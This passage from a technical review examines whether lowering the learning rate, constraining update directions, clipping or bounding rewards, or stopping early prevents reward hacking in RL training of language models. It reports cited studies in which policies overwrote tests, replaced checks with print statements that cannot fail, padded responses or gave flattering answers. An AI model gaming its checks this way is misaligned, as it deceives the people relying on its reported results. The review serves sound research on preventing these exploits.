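Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled responses, so every step includes some random error. A lower rate uses more batches to cover the same distance, which averages out more of that error. At half the rate, the policy should stray about 30% less from the average path, which can affect where it ends up. In an example unrelated to reward hacking, *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that a learning rate five times lower avoided an early performance plateau but made training too slow to be practical.

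The policy also has to sample an exploit before it can learn it, and the number of samples depends on the number of steps, not the learning rate. In one run from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 5 of 76,800 sampled responses used the type of exploit under study, and it never became common. At a lower rate, the policy takes more steps to learn the task, so it has more chances to find a rare exploit first. Suppose an exploit appears once in 50,000 responses and each step samples 256. If the policy needs 100 steps to learn the task, it has a 40% chance of sampling the exploit at least once by then. At half the rate it needs 200 steps, and the chance rises to 64%, although each discovery changes the policy only half as much.

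Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, which complicates the simple prediction. For each weight, Adam averages the gradient over recent steps and divides it by a running measure of recent gradient size. With the settings in the *SimHack* runs, these averages cover roughly the last 10 and 100 steps. Halving the learning rate doesn't lengthen them, so they cover only half as much change in the policy. Adam can also keep taking fairly large steps when the gradient is small, so a lower rate may let the policy settle closer to an optimum.

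A lower rate could even make reward hacking worse. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, studied the gap between gradient flow, which curves continuously, and an actual training step, which goes straight. They showed that gradient descent on a loss E follows more closely the flow for a modified loss,

E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²

The extra term penalizes steepness, and halving the learning rate h halves the term. For a policy that maximizes reward, this amounts to subtracting (h/4)‖∇J‖² from J. Ackermann and colleagues add the same kind of penalty explicitly in gradient regularization. If exploits tend to lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, as they argue, a lower learning rate weakens a built-in protection against exploits.

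Barrett and Dherin demonstrated the effect in a model with two parameters, a and b, whose best solutions all lie on a curve where ab is constant. From the same starting point, a larger learning rate led to a point on that curve where the loss surface was flatter. In image classifiers, larger rates also led to flatter solutions and higher test accuracy.

Barrett and Dherin's theory covers plain gradient descent on the full dataset, so it is only a rough guide to reinforcement learning with Adam. They note that the extra term does not help training escape a local minimum, so it might steer a policy away from an exploit early on but would not move it off an exploit it has already settled on.

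### Experiments that vary the learning rate

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the learning rate can affect more than timing. They trained their small multiplication model at five rates. Tripling the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 let the wrong answer shared by all 64 problems take over. At both rates, however, the final pass rate was within 0.001 of the best at any rate, so both policies had finished learning by the proxy reward, and the slower one was not simply behind.

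When each problem had its own wrong answer, training made those answers rarer at the three lowest rates and more common at the two highest, in all ten seeds. Accuracy collapsed at the two highest rates, to 27.5% at a rate of 0.01. A lower rate therefore helped in both cases, contrary to what implicit gradient regularization would suggest. But these runs used exact gradients instead of sampled responses, and the wrong answers were present from the start, so the results can't show how the learning rate affects noise or the discovery of an exploit.

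For language models, the largest set of relevant runs is the one behind *SimHack*, a simulator that predicts when an exploit will become common. It includes 325 runs on LeetCode problems, with loopholes that let the policy overwrite the tests or hard-code the examples in the prompt. The simulator does not model the policy's weights. Instead it works as follows:

1. It starts from the probability, for each problem, that the untrained policy gives a correct response, an exploit or something else.
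2. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and computes advantages much as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from real runs. For example, an exploit that succeeds on one problem can raise the chance of exploits on others.
4. It scales each adjustment by the learning rate and repeats the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets.

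The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and tested it on eight new set-ups with a 4B model. It predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error of predictions based on five real runs of the same set-up. Its predictions also ranked the set-ups by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for those based on real runs.

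However, only one of the eight set-ups changed the learning rate, from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and both methods had exactly zero error on it. On the other set-ups, both were off by about 8% or more. The zero error most likely means few if any of the lower-rate runs reached the 50% threshold, since the benchmark records the last step as the onset of any run that never reaches it. Without this set-up, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

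The time-rescaling argument predicts much the same result. The learning rate decayed toward zero over each run, and runs with the 4B model averaged about 193 steps. Under that schedule, a 200-step run at the lower rate takes the policy only about as far as the default run goes in its first 50 steps. An exploit that normally appears at step 80 would not appear before the run ended, even if the lower rate only delays it.

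In a separate comparison, the researchers varied only the learning rate and found that the simulator captured the shift in when the exploit began. This supports time-rescaling, because the simulator's updates are proportional to the learning rate. The comparison does not show whether the exploit would eventually have taken over in the slower runs.

The same study delayed the exploit without slowing every update, by reordering the training problems. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orders, then tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, about the delay that halving the learning rate should produce. Accuracy before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the new orders did more than stretch the same training over more steps.

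Ackermann and colleagues tried learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 1.5B model on general instructions. Gradient regularization did best at the highest rate, while training with a KL penalty, with reference resets or with no penalty did best at the middle one. No method did best at the lowest rate, which is a mild argument against lowering it further. But they chose the learning rates by win rate in runs of at most 1,000 steps that stopped early, so a slow run was at a disadvantage even if it hacked less. Another sweep in their appendix compares the KL penalty with gradient regularization at different learning rates, also by final performance, not by when hacking began.

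Other learning-rate sweeps add little evidence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares learning rates for PPO and a new algorithm, but only by the reward that training maximizes, which rises whether or not the model hacks. Çağatan and Akgün's single-seed runs with an entropy bonus are more informative. The 2.8B model failed even at a learning rate twenty times lower, which shows that a large reduction is not always enough.

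None of these language-model experiments ran long enough at a lower learning rate to show whether it prevents the exploit or only delays it. Wong and colleagues tested this for a different change, easier training problems. When they extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, hacking rates and performance barely changed, which suggests that the easier problems had not merely delayed the exploit. A similar test of the learning rate would have to allow for the slower updates. If the exploit normally takes over at step 100, a run at a tenth of the learning rate, with no decay in that rate, would need at least 1,000 steps before the exploit's absence was much evidence of prevention.

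### Changing the direction of updates

A lower learning rate shortens every update but leaves its direction alone. Deng and colleagues instead restrict the direction, using a short period of training on clean examples as a guide. They record how this training changes each weight matrix and extract the main directions of change, called the trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G of each matrix with

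UΛUᵀG

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the most important ones. The rest of the gradient is discarded.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole and tested the method with 1, 5 and 10 trusted directions. They compared it with ordinary training, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), another method that favors flat optima. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole. One pass through the data took about 95 steps.

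| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the exploit took over within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it had not taken over by step 400, at least eight times as long, so it may have been prevented or may have needed more than 400 steps. With 5 or 10 directions, the policy remained free of hacking until about step 200, implying that the exploit appeared later. The scores after two passes come from around step 190, just before that point, so they don't show how much true reward survived.

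If the projection only slowed training, delaying the exploit eightfold should also have slowed honest learning about eightfold. Yet with one trusted direction, the policy exceeded ordinary training's peak true reward within one pass, which suggests that the gradient's direction mattered. The evidence is preliminary because the comparison appears to rest on one run per method. The projection also shrinks the gradient, and no baseline used a lower learning rate, so Deng and colleagues have not fully separated the effects of the gradient's size and direction.

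Their measurements of ordinary training have a similar weakness. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed more consistent in clean runs than in runs that hacked (average similarity was about 0.8 versus 0.6). But the exploit took over during that period, so the change of direction may reflect the new behavior.

Trusted directions use information from clean examples, which a lower learning rate does not. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the training record can guarantee fewer exploits without risking correct responses, because the record does not identify which accepted responses are wrong. This limit applies to a learning rate chosen from that record, but not to trusted directions, provided that the clean examples are free of the exploit.

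## Does clipping or bounding the reward help?

Limiting the reward can weaken exploits that earn unusually high scores, but not those that earn the same score as honest work, as exploits of automatic checks usually do. With reward models, the result depends on the kind of limit. In one experiment, a policy trained with clipped rewards won none of its comparisons with the model it started from, while a policy trained with a smoother limit won about 71%.

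### Clipping in Atari games

Reward clipping began as a numerical convenience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2013 paper, trained agents on seven video games with very different scoring scales. During training, the researchers changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that one learning rate would suit all seven games. The general formula is

clip(r, −c, c) = min(max(r, −c), c)

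Clipping leaves rewards between −c and c unchanged and sets any reward beyond either limit to that limit. With c = 2, rewards of 1.5, 3 and 40 become 1.5, 2 and 2.

The 2013 paper acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the agent then maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. They dropped clipping and rescaled the quantities the agent learns from, without lowering overall performance. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) gives the example of bowling, where an agent trained on clipped rewards gets the same reward for knocking down one pin as for knocking down ten. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*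 (2025) adds that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different game states, so clipping hides information from the agent.

In these games, the clipped score is only a proxy for the true reward, which is the unclipped score. Clipping can therefore create reward hacking, since an agent that always knocks down one bowling pin earns the same clipped score as one that always knocks down ten.

### Which exploits a limit can weaken

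*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered capping rewards as a safety measure. A cap can stop an agent from pursuing an unlikely strategy with an enormous payoff, but it can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The paper also warned that an operator might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step, because otherwise an agent could collect a small reward again and again.

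In the LeetCode experiments, overwriting the tests earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution, so capping the reward would not make the correct solution score higher. A cap of 2 would give both 2 points, and a cap of 0.5 would give the same reward to every response that compiles. In the medical environment of Wong and colleagues, a cap of 0.5 would do harm, because a correct answer would earn no more than a wrong but flattering one.

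Under GRPO, clipping often has no effect at all, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose that 2 of 16 responses earn 3 points and the other 14 earn nothing:

| | No clipping | Clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the two successful responses | 3 | 1 |
| Mean of the group | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.992 | 0.331 |
| Advantage of the two successful responses | +2.65 | +2.65 |
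| Advantage of the other 14 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Clipping divides both the standard deviation and each response's distance from the mean by three, so the advantages don't change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels only affine changes, which multiply every reward by the same number and add a constant. Clipping is not generally affine, but when a group contains only two different rewards, any change that keeps them different and in the same order acts as an affine one.

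Clipping can matter when a group contains three or more different rewards, as it usually does with a reward model. Suppose that one exploit earns 10 points, seven good responses earn 1 and eight poor ones earn 0. The table shows their advantages:

| Response | No clipping | Clipped at 2 | Clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +3.79 | +2.36 | +1.00 |
| Good | −0.03 | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| Poor | −0.45 | −0.92 | −1.00 |

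Without clipping, the exploit inflates the standard deviation so much that good responses get almost no credit. Clipping at 1 restores that credit and cuts the exploit's advantage by almost three-quarters. But the exploit still scores as well as a good response, so training keeps reinforcing it.

A very low score can cause the same problem. *REATS* (2026) trained a language model to combine forecasts, with a reward that fell as the error δ grew. With a reward of −δ, one very bad response made the advantages of all the near-optimal ones almost identical. *REATS* preferred 1/(1 + kδ), which stays between 0 and 1 but keeps falling as δ grows. A hard limit, by contrast, gives every response beyond it the same reward, so the policy can't learn which of them is better.

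PPO doesn't rescale rewards within each group, so clipping can have an effect even when there are only two different rewards. If the operator clips a reward from 3 to 1 but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, the penalty becomes three times as large relative to the reward. Some of the benefit of clipping under PPO may come from this larger relative penalty. But at the low KL weights operators commonly use, even the larger penalty is weak.

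### Clipping in language-model training

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested clipping while training a 7B chat model with PPO. The researchers first standardized the rewards in each batch, then clipped them:

clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

At their tightest limit, δ = 0.3, about three-quarters of responses would score outside the limits if scores were normally distributed. Training stayed stable throughout the run, but the measures that accompany collapse were still rising. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy would also collapse in a longer run, so the tight limit probably only delayed the problem.

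Looser limits led to higher proxy rewards late in training, but not necessarily to better responses in human evaluation. The researchers found it hard to identify the best limit in a few trials and recommended a loose one combined with other constraints. In their experiments, only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long.

A much broader sweep of settings followed in 2024. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 7,494 prompts and studied how far tuning could reduce padding. GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the original model on 300 prompts. The researchers calculated

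win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

A policy just as good as the original therefore scores 50. Because GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, they plotted the win score against average response length and compared the best scores at each length.

The PPO hyperparameter grid had 324 combinations of three learning rates, three limits on the policy's probability ratio, four KL weights, three reward-clipping settings and three batch sizes. The runs with the lowest KL weight were not finished. A length penalty was tested separately.

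| Setting | Values tried with PPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight | 0.0025 to 0.02 | A heavier penalty limited length but lowered the win score; the weight mattered little once clipping was in use |
| PPO's limit on the probability ratio | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, tighter limits gained about 2.5 points; with it, 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2 |
| Responses sampled before each set of updates | 32, 64, 256 | Larger batches led to longer responses and no better win scores |
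| Reward clipping, c | 2, 4, none | Some limits raised the win score near the original length |
| Length penalty per token | 0.00005 to 0.001 | Better win scores for a given length |

The batch size result surprised the researchers. With 256 responses per batch, an older version of the policy had written most of the responses used in the updates. The researchers had expected this to help because the older version would be less likely to have learned the exploit.

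Chen and colleagues also tried clipping with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value model. A well-chosen limit helped again, but c = 1 could hinder learning because better responses beyond the limit got no extra reward. They found no simple rule for choosing the settings. The best results came from tuning all of them together, and the best value of each depended on the others. The sweep also varied the learning rate, but the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

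Changing the reward model worked better than tuning. Chen and colleagues separated length from quality in its score:

1. The reward model reads a response and produces a quality score and a length score.
2. During reward-model training, their sum has to predict which response people preferred.
3. An additional loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation toward one.
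4. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the quality score.

Kendall's τ between reward and length, which measures how closely the two rankings agree, fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on the quality score beat the best baseline results, even though the baselines had clipping, length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who rated responses of similar length also preferred these policies' responses.

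The new reward model still wasn't reliable. When people had preferred the shorter response, it agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. The study used length to measure reward hacking, so it could easily have missed other exploits.

### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the hard limit with a smooth curve. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response with one from the reference model and gives the policy

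sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the two responses. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that a person prefers the policy's response. Equal scores earn 0.5, and a lead of 5 points earns 0.993.

PAR keeps the reward between 0 and 1, partly to protect PPO's value model. Extreme rewards can destabilize its predictions, which leads to overly large changes in the policy. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. But they used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound a million, so the theorem is of little use for understanding their runs. Their training curves are better evidence, since the value model's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR.

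Subtracting r_ref starts training near the steepest part of the sigmoid, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and the difference in their scores is near zero. Raising that difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy can therefore learn quickly at first but gains little from pushing scores to extremes. Without the subtraction, ordinary responses might fall on a flat part of the curve, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

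The researchers tested these choices by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Centered curves gave higher win rates than uncentered ones. A curve that rose slowly at first and then leveled off abruptly did poorly early in training and led to reward hacking later. The method averages over ten reference responses per prompt by default, but using just one worked about as well.

They also compared PAR with seven other methods. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged its responses against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates in the table are adjusted for response length.

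| Method | Change to the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 50.0% | 899 |
| Ordinary PPO | None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clip | Limits one standard deviation from a running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Meanstd | Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Minmax | Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
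| LSC | Logarithm of a sigmoid, with an upper limit only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Reg | Extra regularization in training the reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 |
| ODIN | Quality score separated from length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| WARM | One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the difference from the reference response | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped policy failed as badly as the one trained on raw scores, probably because the clipping limits followed the running mean. As the policy learned to earn higher scores, the mean rose, and so did the upper limit. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling on the reward, lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking.

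The ODIN result conflicts with the earlier study. ODIN's reward model was meant to remove the incentive for padding, yet training with it produced the longest responses in the table. This shows that ODIN can fail in another setting, but not that it fails in general, because the two studies used different models and data and this comparison appears to rest on one run per method.

Fu and colleagues then continued training with the three best methods for a second pass. The win rates of Minmax and WARM declined, but PAR's stayed high and fairly stable. They still claim only that PAR "delays the onset of reward hacking", and they acknowledge that it did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was to keep the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to choose a stopping point.

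The formula suggests why PAR may only delay the exploit. Suppose a good response scores 2 points above the reference and an exploit scores 8 points above it. PAR reduces the gap between them from 6 points to 0.12, but the exploit still earns more. At the KL weight of 0.005 used in these runs, a gain of 0.12 outweighs the penalty for about 24 nats of divergence. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of responses needs only 6.9 nats to take over.

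The reward model's predicted preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, then became less reliable. PAR reduces the policy's incentive to go beyond that level but doesn't remove it.

### Bounded rewards under GRPO

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with raw rewards on four models and several algorithms. The benefit was largest with algorithms that use a value model, such as PPO and A2C. Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B collapsed under ordinary PPO but remained stable with PAR. Under A2C, Gemma2-2B's final win rate was about 74% with PAR and 40% without it.

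PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value model to protect. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate without PAR fell from about 68% to 52% as the proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell while the proxy reward rose, but it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained reward hacking with or without PAR, and its final win rate was slightly higher without it, at 84% against 81%. Two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B PPO runs and preferred the PAR policy 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's overall win rates, at least for PPO, although the raters were not independent of the study.

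*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that a small, bounded reward can still ruin a GRPO run. Wang trained Qwen3 models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Completing a task earned 10 points. The model also predicted what it would observe next, and at each step it earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. Over a whole task, these bonuses could total at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

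The bonus became important when every attempt in a group failed, because it was then one of the few differences between them. If s is the unweighted bonus and λ its weight, and other differences are negligible, the standardized advantage is

λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

GRPO's usual normalization cancels the bonus's weight, λ, so a tiny bonus has as much influence as a large one. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference. The 4B model learned to predict its observations perfectly by staying in familiar situations, and its success rate fell to 1%, compared with 49.5% in the run without the bonus. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the normalization collapsed.

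When Wang subtracted the group's mean but no longer divided by its standard deviation, the success rate recovered to 51.6%. The bonus still didn't help, since the same algorithm without it reached 52.6%. Most of these comparisons used one seed, but the cancellation follows from the formula. Operators using GRPO therefore have to check what the normalization does to small reward differences, in addition to keeping rewards bounded as Fu and colleagues advise.

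Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, had the same problem with image and video models. They put a smooth upper limit on the reward, based on the scores of real images or videos with the desired attribute, such as the look of an oil painting. This gives the operator a basis for choosing the limit. With a method that follows the reward's gradient directly, the limit balanced the attribute and visual quality better than maximizing the raw score did.

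GRPO's normalization can remove the scale that makes a limit on the reward useful, so Weng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed scaling for each stage of training. The resulting models expressed the attribute more strongly when asked and added it less often when not asked. But the researchers also changed the order of training and, for video, how the algorithm assigned credit, so the improvement may not all come from the scaling.

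With fixed scaling, clipping would change the advantages in the earlier example with 16 responses. A limit of 1 would reduce the advantage of the two successful responses from 2.63 to 0.88. But every advantage in the group would shrink by the same factor, and Adam's rescaling would cancel much of that reduction. If one of the two successful responses were an exploit and the other honest, they would still receive equal credit.

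## Can stopping early, or changing the settings mid-run, save a run?

Stopping early can keep most of a run's gains if the operator has some sign that the true reward is near its peak. It gives up much more potential improvement when an exploit takes over while the policy still has a lot to learn. Researchers know little about rescuing a run once an exploit has taken over, because nearly all experiments apply their remedy from the first step.

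### The best stopping point

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores, R(d) = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, gives an exact formula for the best stopping point. Its slope is α − β − β log d, where β is again the curve's constant and not a penalty weight. The slope is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the policy has gained βd* in gold reward. The gold reward falls back to its starting level when α = β log d, at d = exp(α/β), which is e times d*. The KL divergence is d², so it is then e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

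With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 3.1 at d* = 10.3, which is a KL divergence of 106 nats. At 786 nats, the policy is no better than when it started. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaks at step 100 would lose its whole gain by about step 270.

The curve also shows how much gain is lost by stopping too early or too late. If x is the distance d divided by d*, the policy has a fraction x(1 − log x) of the best possible gain, whatever the values of α and β.

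| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

The peak is broad, and stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. Stopping after half the ideal number of steps keeps 85% of the gain, while training for twice the ideal number keeps 61%. The top row is the least reliable, because Gao and colleagues say their formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

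However, a small change in the constants can move the peak a long way. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 moves it from 106 nats to 20. An operator who stopped at 106 nats when the peak was at 20 would keep only 38% of the peak gain, while one who stopped at 20 when the peak was at 106 would keep 80%.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, β depended on the size of the reward model, so a new reward model needs a new stopping point. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. In the direct alignment methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested, however, the smallest model deteriorated much sooner than the largest, so an operator cannot assume that a peak found with a small policy will apply to a large one.

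### Finding the peak without a gold reward model

The most direct way to find the peak is to have people keep judging the policy's outputs during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts. Throughout training, they collected human comparisons between the current policy's texts and the starting model's. These comparisons measure the true reward only if the raters judge well. The summarizing policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspect that some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

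Other operators use a fixed limit on divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discards any run that ends more than 20 nats from the starting model because, in its authors' experience, larger values went with repetitive reward hacking. No single limit suits every reward model, however. On Gao and colleagues' curve with α = 1, a limit of 20 nats would fall almost exactly at the peak for β = 0.4 and would keep 80% of the maximum gain for β = 0.3. For β = 0.6, the peak would be at 4 nats, and a policy at 20 nats would keep only 39%.

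An operator could also set the length of the run using a forecast of when the exploit will begin, such as the forecasts *SimHack* produces, but these do not predict how much the policy will have learned by then.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that stopping training early enough can prevent any fall in true reward, if the operator knows how far apart the proxy and true rewards can be.

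Their geometric argument starts with a policy's occupancy measure, a list of numbers recording how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each number by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

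Suppose the operator knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

To see why, let φ be the angle between the policy's current direction and the proxy reward. The proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. A true reward at angle θ from the proxy can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. For θ = 30°, the operator stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate. For θ = 60°, the threshold is 87% of the maximum rate, so a poor proxy allows very little training.

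If the gain per unit of distance falls steadily along the training path, the rule also picks the policy on that path with the best worst-case true reward. Otherwise, training may stop too soon, but the true reward still does not fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards in some of the squares. They varied the size of the world, the rewards and the distance between proxy and true reward, which gave 30,400 data points. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but the policy lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In about four-fifths of cases there was no fall to prevent, so any reward lost by stopping early brought no benefit. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers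 recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The operator would have to estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be expensive and noisy. The operator also needs a value for θ, which they suggest estimating from the data used to build the reward model or from expert judgments. They warn that if θ is set too low, the policy may turn out as bad as it would with no stopping rule.

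An exploit like overwriting the tests would probably cause that error. As it spreads, the proxy reward rises steeply for a small change in behavior, so a rule with a moderate θ would let training continue. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the true angle would be larger than the operator had assumed. But a θ large enough to cover the exploit could end the run before the policy had learned much.

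### Stopping when a detector reacts

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, base the decision to stop on how unusual the policy's responses have become. Their method, InfoRM, works as follows:

1. A reward model compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. Its training favors information that predicts human preferences and discards the rest.
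2. Before reinforcement learning, the software records the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for the starting model's responses.
3. During the run, it computes how far each new response's vector s is from that mean, using the squared Mahalanobis distance (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). This distance counts a deviation as large if the starting model's responses rarely vary in that direction.
4. If the vectors are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, called chi-squared. The software marks a response as an outlier if a distance that large would have a probability below, for example, 1%.
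5. The operator watches the share of outliers and stops the run when it climbs.

In runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early on and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently among the outliers.

Miao and colleagues tried the stopping method on Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. The stopped run had a much higher win rate than the run that continued, and a higher win rate than a full run with a KL penalty. The penalty was a strong baseline, since the researchers had chosen its weight from eight values between 0.0001 and 1.

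This result is compatible with the AlpacaFarm experiment of Ackermann and colleagues, in which a KL penalty helped even though every run stopped early. Miao and colleagues tested early stopping as an alternative to a penalty, while Ackermann and colleagues compared early stopping alone with early stopping plus a penalty. Both results could hold if the two remedies complement each other.

The comparison favored stopping in one respect, because it used general instructions and helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty was relatively weak. On helpfulness prompts, a Llama2-7B policy trained on InfoRM's own reward beat the penalized policy 64% of the time and lost 10%. On prompts about avoiding harm, where reward hacking was more common, the InfoRM policy won only 35% of the time and lost 28%. Stopping might not have beaten the penalty on those prompts.

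The method also requires a special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors did not reliably indicate reward hacking. An operator who has trained the special model may be better off using it as the reward from the start. Since the detector measures distance from the starting model's responses, a policy that learned a new skill could also trigger it. Miao and colleagues tested it on exploits of reward models, such as repetition and excessive caution, but not on exploits of automatic checks.

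### How much the policy has learned when the exploit begins

On Gao and colleagues' curve, the policy gains nothing more from that proxy after the peak. But when the scorer is an automatic check with a loophole, the policy can come to rely on the loophole long before it has learned all it could.

In the number puzzle of Khalifa and colleagues, models started cheating as their true reward changed, but the type of change differed between models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, started when the true reward leveled off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had first seen a few cheating examples, started within 100 steps, when the true reward dropped.

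A plateau may not be the limit of what a model can learn, so stopping there may sacrifice more than it appears to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had certainly not reached its limit when its true reward dropped. With a penalty for detected cheating, the same model's true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training, and it rose higher still when the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand. Stopping at the drop would have avoided the collapse but missed those later gains.

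*From Rebound to Remedy* describes an even earlier takeover. On medium and hard LeetCode problems, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B went through the same three phases in all five seeds:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still contained real checks, which the model's own solution could not pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly attempted honest solutions, but few of them were correct.
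3. After about step 25, it returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This version soon dominated.

Stopping a run before the third phase would cut seven-eighths of its 200 training steps and leave a policy that still solved few problems.

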